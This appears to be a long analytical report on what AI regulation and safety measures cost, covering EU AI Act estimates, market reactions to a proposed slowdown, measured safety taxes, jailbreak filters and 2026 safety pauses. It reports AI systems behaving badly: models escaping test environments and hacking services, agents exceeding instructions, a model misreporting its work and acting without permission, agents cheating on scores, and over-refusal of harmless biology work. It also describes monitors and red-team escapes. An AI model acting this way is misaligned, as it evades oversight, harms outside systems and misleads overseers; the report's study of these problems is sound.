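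Some of the apps that disappeared were also harmful. According to Kollnig and Binns, many copycat apps in Google's store reused a paid app's code and added software that tracked users for advertisers. A column in The Irish Times criticized the study for treating apps built on gathering more personal data as innovation. The estimate of consumer surplus is open to the same criticism, because it is based on how many people use each app. Users who don't know what an app does with their data may value it more than they would if they knew. An estimate of the cost of AI restrictions would be similarly flawed if it counted the lost sales of a dangerous model but ignored the harm avoided.

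### What the EU's AI Act costs

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their makers must test and document them, manage their risks and allow for human oversight. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), written for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting every such requirement from scratch would add about €29,000, or 17 percent, to the cost of a typical €170,000 system.

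Others soon quoted the 17 percent as though it applied to AI in general. Benjamin Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, claimed that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Renda and two co-authors replied that this misread their study. The 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 percent of AI systems, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. If 10 percent of systems are high-risk and each costs 17 percent more, the average cost of AI rises by 1.7 percent.

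Mueller also warned that a small company with one high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. That is about the sum of two figures from the study, the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system (€330,000) and a year's upkeep (about €71,000). A company that already has a quality management system, as makers of medical devices generally do, would pay far less, but the cost could be prohibitive for a company without one.

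Few of these predictions can be checked yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The 2021 figures are also of little use for frontier models, because the EU later added separate duties for general-purpose models.

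Europeans have had to wait for some AI products, mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American launch. Apple's AI features came to iPhones in the EU in the spring of 2025, about five months later than in the United States, and Apple blamed a European competition law. Meta's AI assistant also arrived that spring, after a dispute with the Irish privacy regulator delayed it. These delays show that companies will withhold products from a large market when they are unsure about its rules, but they don't measure the cost of the AI Act. A company may also have commercial reasons to launch in one place first or to blame a law it dislikes.

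### Whether advance estimates prove too high

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, 2000) compared advance estimates of what regulation would cost in other industries with later evidence. It covered more than two dozen environmental and workplace safety rules, mostly American, and found that estimates of total cost were too high more often than too low.

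This was partly because the rules achieved less than regulators expected. Some companies did not comply, and in other cases there was less pollution to remove than regulators had thought. This lowered both the total cost and the benefit. Regulators underestimated the cost of each unit of improvement, such as a tonne of pollution avoided, about as often as they overestimated it.

Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits to pollute, were the exception. They let companies choose the cheapest way to comply, and their unit costs were consistently lower than regulators had predicted. New technology that nobody had foreseen was an important reason.

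The same might happen with AI if a rule set a safety target and let developers find the cheapest way to meet it, as the AI Futures Project's cap on risk would. A pause leaves little room for such invention because it forbids the training that developers would otherwise try to make cheaper.

The record also mainly covers the direct cost of compliance. It leaves out products that companies never launch, which were the largest loss in the study of apps. An advance estimate could therefore be too high for compliance but still below the total cost.

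### The markets on 14 September 2026

Amodei proposed a slowdown in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on Saturday, 12 September. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk supported him that weekend. When markets opened on Monday, shares in companies that supply AI developers with chips fell sharply. L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* gives the falls for individual companies, and CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) gives the fall in the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies. Mint reported how far prices had fallen at their lowest point that day.

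| Company or index | Fall reported for the day | Fall at the lowest point |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3% | 4.3% |
| AMD | 4% | 6.5% |
| Intel | 6% | 8% |
| SoftBank | 11% | Not reported |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1% | 1.7% |

Shares in some of the largest chip buyers rose. By late morning, Alphabet was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. Amazon, another large buyer, was down 1.6 percent.

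Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. As long as AI keeps improving quickly, the large technology companies have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slowed, they could stop building and profit from what they already have. Their revenue could continue to grow while their spending fell. The companies that sell them equipment would lose sales.

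A fall in Nvidia's share price is therefore partly a transfer to its customers. In an invented example, technology companies plan to buy $10 billion of chips that cost $3 billion to make. As a group, they would earn only $6 billion from the chips, because each is buying partly to avoid losing customers to the others. If a slowdown lets all of them cancel, the chipmaker loses $7 billion of profit, while the buyers gain $4 billion by saving $10 billion and giving up $6 billion. Shareholders as a whole lose $3 billion, less than half of the chipmaker's loss.

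If the chips would have earned the buyers $12 billion instead, cancelling would cost the buyers $2 billion, in addition to the $7 billion it would cost the chipmaker. The gains at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta suggest that investors thought those companies were closer to the first example. But share prices don't reflect what users lose when better services arrive later, or most of what the public gains from lower risk.

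Other news also moved prices that day. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel because of attacks in the Middle East, the interest rate on ten-year American government debt touched 5 percent, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Higher interest rates tend to hurt the share prices of companies that expect most of their profits far in the future, including many technology companies. SoftBank had an additional problem because it owns a stake in OpenAI, and Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

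The gap between the stock returns of chipmakers and their customers is better evidence that investors reacted to the slowdown than the fall in the Nasdaq, because oil and interest rates should have affected both groups. But the gap can't measure the harm to chipmakers, because the slowdown would affect their customers too.

The size of the moves also depends on how much more likely investors thought a slowdown had become. If a real slowdown would reduce Nvidia's value by 30 percent and investors raised their estimate of its chance by 10 percentage points, the share price should fall by 3 percent. It should also fall by 3 percent if a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's value by 6 percent and investors raised their estimate by 50 points. On 14 September, the S&P 500 was down 0.6 percent at its lowest, far less than the 27.8 percent that McCluskey predicts for a two-year restriction. Even if the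 calls for a slowdown caused the whole drop, his prediction could be right if investors thought such a restriction had become only about 2 percentage points more likely.

Several analysts doubted that much would change. Luria told Roytburg that developers were not really slowing down until they announced a halt to training. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, told the L.A. Times that he expected no material slowdown. The market reaction is therefore much stronger evidence of who would lose from a slowdown than of how much they would lose.

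### Smaller developers and consumers

In the weeks that followed, some smaller developers argued that a slowdown would protect the companies calling for it. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a slowdown arranged privately among companies would lock in the advantage of the few that already have the most computing power, money and customers.

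Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, told NPR that smaller companies might have to sell themselves to a leading one or close. Luria also suspects a commercial motive. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation and shape it, which could keep competitors out. The smaller companies have a commercial interest too, since they would gain from a rule that restrained only the leaders.

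Whether they are right depends on what the rule forbids. A halt to all training would preserve every gap, and Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. A pause only on models stronger than existing ones would let followers catch up, and the leaders would then have to compete on price and service. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, expected the second outcome, writing that day that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, other developers could use the time to close the gap.

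Rules that require paperwork or tests can also favour large companies, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. A €330,000 quality management system would cost 3.3 percent of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of €10 million, and about 0.003 percent for one with €10 billion. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small companies or those that train only weaker models. An exemption is harder to justify if a small company's model is as dangerous as a large one's.

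Consumers may also bear part of the cost. In September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in an American federal court. According to NPR, the customers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would delay improvements to their paid subscriptions. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers then pay the same for less. A slowdown could affect subscribers in a similar way even if the companies' motive is safety.

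The suit makes voluntary coordination riskier for developers. In Gan's model, each developer has much less reason to slow down alone than under a common rule, so they need a way to act together. Legislation would provide one without a private agreement and let elected officials decide how much delay consumers should accept.

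## Measured costs of making language models safer

A cheap way of making AI safe would reduce the need for legislation and private agreements. Researchers have measured how some safety methods affect a language model's performance, usually by testing the model before and after applying the method. If a model answers 80 percent of mathematics questions correctly before safety training and 76 percent afterwards, the safety tax on that test is 4 percentage points.

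Most of these methods are part of post-training, which turns a raw text-predicting model into a usable assistant. Others add a filter around a finished model, which doesn't change the model's abilities but makes it more expensive to run. The measured effects range from a severe loss of reasoning ability to a small gain.

### Training on human ratings

OpenAI found an early example when it trained GPT-3, then its main language model, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of this training. First, contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to give answers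 that the second model scored highly.

The resulting model scored worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. To limit the drop, Ouyang and colleagues used each update to train the model both to get higher ratings and to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. They called the final model InstructGPT. The table shows scores for the largest version, with a few worked examples provided before each question.

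| Test | GPT-3 | Trained on ratings | Trained on ratings and ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Questions within a conversation (QuAC) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
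| Judging whether one statement implies another (RTE) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Adding ordinary text to the training recovered about three-quarters of the loss on DROP and translation, and all of it on SQuADv2, QuAC and HellaSwag. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, InstructGPT still scored 59.9 on SQuADv2, below GPT-3's 64.3. Training on the ratings alone improved the score on RTE.

The remedy roughly doubled the time this stage of training took. Even with the ordinary text added, the stage used only about 1.6 percent as much computing power as GPT-3's original training.

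Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Leike measures the performance tax in extra computing power, so by his measure the tax on answering customers' requests was strongly negative.

But most of this gain came from following instructions, which is different from refusing to do harm. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be offensive. It was no less biased on the two bias tests. It also gave tips on stealing from a grocery store, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to prioritizing helpfulness in training. The negative tax is therefore good evidence that training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful, but much weaker evidence that training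 it to protect other people does.

### A cost that shrank in larger models

A few months earlier, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic had tried a simpler method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They put 14 invented conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, before each request. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate, and the models tended to continue the same way without further training.

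Askell and colleagues tried this on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On two coding tests, the smaller models did considerably worse when the conversations came before the problem, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. Askell and colleagues suggest that the long text confused the smaller models.

The loss in performance did not shrink with model size on every test. On Lambada, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse. Changing the format of the questions affected the Lambada score far more than the conversations did, so the details of a test can easily obscure a small loss.

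Processing 4,600 extra words also takes computing power on every request. Askell and colleagues avoided this by training a copy of the model to behave as if it had been given the conversations. People comparing the two versions preferred the one given the actual conversations about 53 percent of the time, so the training may have slightly lowered quality.

The models did better on tests of harmlessness, and the largest ones improved most, even though none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. But the intervention was mild, and Askell and colleagues warn that stronger ones may reduce performance more.

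### Reasoning models that became worse at reasoning

Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three such models with 32 billion parameters each. Other developers had trained all three to reason, starting from the same ordinary model. Huang and colleagues then gave each one safety training on 1,000 examples of harmful questions and suitable answers.

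They compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, the model gives a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then refuses. In SafeChain, made by other researchers, the model reasons at length before responding. The table shows the results for the model s1.1-32B. The reasoning score is an average over tests of competition mathematics and advanced science, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

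| Stage of training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training the model to reason made it far less safe. Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

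The other two models took only the science test. After training with DirectRefusal, each lost about 15 points. After training with SafeChain, one lost 1 point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The other lost 8 points and became no safer, as its harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

The safety training for s1.1-32B took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs. In Leike's terms, the development tax was close to zero but the performance tax was very large, so an estimate based only on the cost of training would have missed almost all of the loss.

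These figures probably overstate what a careful developer would lose. Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, after the reasoning training. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, they mixed in nothing to preserve the model's other skills. Training the model to think briefly before every refusal may also have taught it to think less about everything else. By contrast, the Chinese developer DeepSeek says the final training stage of its R1 model was meant to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

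Huang and colleagues also measure harm broadly. One question they use to illustrate a harmful answer asks for a Spanish swear word. Refusing such questions may make a model more polite without making it much less dangerous, so it is unclear how large the tax is for a given reduction in serious harm.

Several groups have since tried to reduce the loss. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one method identifies the parameters that matter most for reasoning and freezes them during safety training. Another uses shorter chains of reasoning in the safety examples. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead combines moderately difficult examples with rewards that a computer can check, with the aim of improving safety without any loss of reasoning ability.

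*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the remedies known at the time reduced the tax but left a slight loss. But its definition of the tax treats some loss as inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with the gains Askell and colleagues found in large models. *SAVeR²* uses a more neutral definition, under which the tax is zero whenever the reasoning score stays level or rises.

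### Cheaper fine-tuning, and when the tax vanishes

Safety training can also do less damage if it changes less of the model. Huang and colleagues adjusted every parameter. Mou and colleagues (2025) used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. This takes less computing power. It also kept the model's other abilities within 1 percent of their original level, according to Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*

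Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, explains this result with a geometric theory of the tax. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that a model becomes safer when its representations move in one direction, and better at mathematics, for example, when they move in another. For a single ability,

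tax rate = cos²(angle between the safety direction and the ability's direction)

The tax rate is zero when the safety direction and the ability direction are at right angles, just as walking due north takes someone no further east. With several abilities, the rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space spanned by the ability directions. It is zero only if the safety direction is at right angles to all of them, in which case a developer could make the model safer without changing any of those abilities.

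A developer can make a model safer without changing any of its abilities as long as the tax rate is below 1. The safety gained is a share √(1 − tax rate) of what an unrestricted change of the same size would bring. That share is 87 percent at a tax rate of 0.25, 32 percent at 0.9, and zero at 1.

However, squaring removes the distinction between helping and harming an ability. The rate is 0.25 whether the directions are 60 or 120 degrees apart, but the change that most improves safety also improves the ability at 60 degrees and harms it at 120. Young's equations allow for the first case, which Young calls a negative tax. A positive rate therefore shows that safety and ability are linked, but the developer loses something only if improving one harms the other.

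In Young's theory, the rate has two parts. One part exists because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, so their directions overlap by accident. If the directions are random, this part roughly equals the number of unrelated abilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 40 abilities, it would be 1 percent in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.25 percent in one with 16,000. It would not shrink if the number of abilities grew as fast as the number of dimensions.

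The other part comes from the tasks themselves and remains no matter how large the model is. For example, knowledge of advanced chemistry overlaps with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. Young thinks persuasion and manipulation may also draw on the same skills. No technique could remove the dangerous use of such abilities and keep all of the legitimate use.

The same reasoning roughly explains why low-rank adaptation does so little harm to other abilities. A correction confined to 8 of 4,096 dimensions should disturb an unrelated ability by about 0.2 percent on average, which fits the result of Mou and colleagues. But Young does not count this as evidence for the theory, because other models of the tradeoff would fit the result equally well. Young ran no experiments, and proposes measuring the drop in performance on each task across models of different sizes to see where it disappears.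 The results of Askell and colleagues look similar, since the drop disappeared on code but not on Lambada, but they did not change the models' parameters in those tests.

The theory describes average behaviour after small changes to a model. Young expects the tax to be higher for safety that must withstand deliberate attack.

### Filters against deliberate attack

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic places around a model to protect it against attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as explaining school chemistry (permitted) and buying restricted chemicals (forbidden). Language models then write many examples of each kind, which the researchers use to train two smaller filters. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it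 and can stop it partway through.

The filters are meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

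That early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Sharma and colleagues built an improved one focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests, a model with the improved filters refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without them. The filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and, on real traffic to Anthropic's Claude, raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

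The 3,000 hours of human attacks therefore tested the earlier version, while the low cost was measured on the improved one. Automated tests suggest that the improved version is also robust, but they try known kinds of attack, which is a weaker test than having hundreds of people with a financial incentive look for new ones.

A 23.7 percent overhead is large in a competitive market. If running the model makes up half of a company's costs, the filters raise its total costs by about 12 percent, slightly more than the difference between the two sellers in the earlier example. If the same filters worked on a model that cost twice as much to run, the overhead would be about 12 percent instead of 24.

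The increase in refusals looks small because it is an average over all users. Safety measures can make models refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, much more often in fields close to a dangerous subject. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to assess biological sequences, some of which encoded toxins.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
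|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

A biologist using Sonnet 5 for this work would be refused help with more than a third of the harmless sequences, though most of the model's users would never notice. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. Better distinguishing harmless sequences from toxins can therefore prevent many needless refusals without giving up much caution. Haiku 4.5 refused neither harmless sequences nor toxins. A model that refuses a toxin may be avoiding the subject rather than recognising the danger.

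### Converting an overhead into months

An overhead in computing power is easier to compare with a pause when it is expressed as time. If the price of a given level of performance falls 5 to 10 times a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025, a developer that pays extra for safety can offer today's performance at today's price a little later. The delay is

months = 12 × ln(1 + overhead) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

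where ln is the natural logarithm. With an overhead of 25 percent, close to that of Anthropic's filters, the safe model costs 1.25 times as much to run. A price that falls fivefold in a year takes about 1.7 months to fall by a factor of 1.25, and one that falls tenfold takes about 1.2 months.

| Overhead | If prices fall 5 times a year | If prices fall 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 months | 0.5 months |
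| 25% | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 100% | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 300% | 10.3 months | 7.2 months |

By this measure, even a safety method that doubled the cost of running a model would delay a developer by less than half a year. This result depends on prices continuing to fall quickly. If prices only halved each year, a 25 percent increase in cost would be equivalent to a delay of 3.9 months.

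Unsafe competitors' costs keep falling too, so the safe developer stays a month or two behind and pays 25 percent more at every point. That can matter a great deal to customers who choose by price. In Gan's model of a race between three developers, arriving 1.2 to 1.7 months late would lower a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 percent to about 31 percent. But that figure is for releasing a new model late, and a developer with expensive filters might still release its model first.

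The conversion also applies only to the cost of running a model. It leaves out over-refusals, the researchers' time, any delay before release and lost ability. Huang and colleagues' model became less capable than it had been before its reasoning training, and waiting for cheaper computing would not restore that ability. If a frontier model loses ability, there may be no more capable model to run in its place.

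### Safety training designed by AI

The development tax could fall if AI systems did the safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten faults in other models. The faults included deception, flattery, compliance with jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants).

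Five copies of Claude worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. For each method, they had about 30 minutes on one graphics chip to retrain a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They could not see the test questions or train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

For all ten faults, the best method improved the model on the tests the copies were working towards and on one they had not seen. The improvements also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the improvements were partial. In one set of experiments on flattery, the full system closed less than 30 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

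Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. Claude's best method beat the best human idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured Claude, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Five copies of Claude working for 48 hours at roughly $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding the graphics chips and the initial literature review, while one researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours costs $1,200.

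Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, school mathematics or following precise instructions, but the final models still lost some ability. Eight of the ten matched or beat their earlier scores in general knowledge, and seven did so in mathematics, where the model trained against reward hacking lost 10 points. All ten became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

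These losses passed the check because the tests were small. Each test had only 200 instructions, so a model's score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before Chen and colleagues could be confident that the loss was not due to chance. They acknowledge that the check could rule out only a collapse in ability. But all ten scores fell. If safety training had no effect on following instructions and the results were independent, that would happen only about once in 1,000 times. The results weren't fully independent, because the ten runs used the same instructions and some of the same models, but the pattern still suggests that safety training made the models worse at following instructions.

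The search may have contributed to that tax. Claude earned a higher score for more safety but nothing for preserving more ability than the check required, so a method that gained a little safety would have ranked higher even if it gave up 8 points of instruction-following. A developer that scored both safety and ability might find a method that preserves more ability, though perhaps a less protective one.

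Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had been through only some of Anthropic's safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for it and, after about 60 hours, had found a set of about 2,400 that raised the model's score on simulated conversations to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full safety training, scored 72 percent. Published training methods for two other models used from 300,000 to more than a million human or automated comparisons, so safety data could become much cheaper. But the score covered only the same ten faults, and a model could match Opus 4.8 on those while being much less safe in other ways.

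### Faults that the tests miss

To calculate a safety tax, researchers have to know how much safer a model has become. All these experiments measure the tax of a known remedy for a visible fault, such as a harmful answer or a false statement, so they can't measure the tax of fixing a fault that no test detects.

This matters more for models that can recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a model lies in 20 percent of conversations, and training teaches it to be honest whenever a conversation looks like a test. Its measured honesty rises from 80 to 100 percent and its other abilities don't change, so the safety tax appears to be zero. But if real conversations never look like tests to the model, it still lies to users in 20 percent of them.

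When working on the stronger model, Chen and colleagues rejected training data that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested. This guards against one source of false improvement, but only as far as researchers can measure what a model notices. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues expect that, in that case, safety research could improve more slowly than capability research, where it is easier to see whether a change has worked.

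Automating the research doesn't remove the difficulty. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much safety research consists of judgments that people find hard to check. Even without trying to deceive anyone, automated researchers could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A developer could then release an unsafe model while believing it was safe.

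In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 39 of 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. An AI monitor scanned the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious case in full. None of the cheating attempts became a final method. But the agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating. Checking the work of a system that was trying to hide its cheating would probably cost more, and none of the measured taxes includes that cost.

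## What safety problems cost AI developers in 2026

Laboratory measurements also leave out the cost of stopping work to repair a safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work for such repairs in 2026, and their own accounts give some idea of what they lost, mostly in time rather than money. The table lists the main interruptions. GPT-6.1 Astra was the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

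| Company | What it stopped or held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the tasks it uses in training | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | Most new product features, while about 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | April to early summer for most teams |
| OpenAI | Training of the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks, after an incident in July |
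| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training tasks | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training new frontier models | Six weeks |

Most of these steps affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. During this stage a model may run code and use online tools, so it can do harm before its release.

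### OpenAI's two pauses

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It soon let them run code again with restrictions, then reviewed each research project before letting it resume.

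OpenAI announced the two-week training pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, but the largest stayed on hold. If that hold began when OpenAI disclosed the incident, around 21 July, it lasted more than five weeks.

Monitoring will remain a cost after the repairs are done. OpenAI now runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every step. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which can alert staff. The company estimates that this uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it covers, though the figure varies widely between projects. If inference made up 60 percent of the computing power in a training run, monitoring would add about 12 percent to the run's total.

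The 20 percent overhead of OpenAI's monitoring is close to the 23.7 percent overhead of Anthropic's filters against chemical weapons. But the filters are meant to catch misuse by customers, while the monitoring is meant to catch unauthorised actions by the model itself, so a developer worried about both may have to pay for both. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a 20 percent overhead is equivalent to reaching the same price about 1 to 1.4 months later.

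The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, which would mean the pause began around 20 September. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites.

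Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they found and says no easy route to the internet would have let agents hide from its monitors. It told the Associated Press that it expects to pause again as AI develops and other problems emerge.

### Limits on Astra and a cancelled release

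OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra over concerns about the model's hacking ability. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that this ability had reached a critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

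By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the resulting limits. OpenAI would first give the advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers, then extend them to more people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It would refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

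OpenAI warned that its monitors might also interrupt other customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a business runs through its own software stops. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* gives no comparable figure for how often the safeguards stop harmless work.

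OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the new model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done. She said it also pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, so it has not lost everything it spent on training.

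Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. That is plausible, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. To use invented figures, if GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in $2 billion from its new abilities but lost $1.5 billion from customers who found it unreliable, cancelling it would have cost OpenAI only $500 million. The limits on Astra's cyber features are a clearer case of a safety tax, because they protect other people by withholding something that some customers want.

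### Anthropic's diverted staff and paused training

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside environment that mistakenly had internet access. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately allowed internet access.

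Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes the company's response. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning while it built a detector for escape attempts. Both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed by the time of the post, but some training tasks still needed a manual review or a better detector.

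Anthropic began reassigning about 150 product engineers in April, well before it knew of these incidents. Its security team had decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work.

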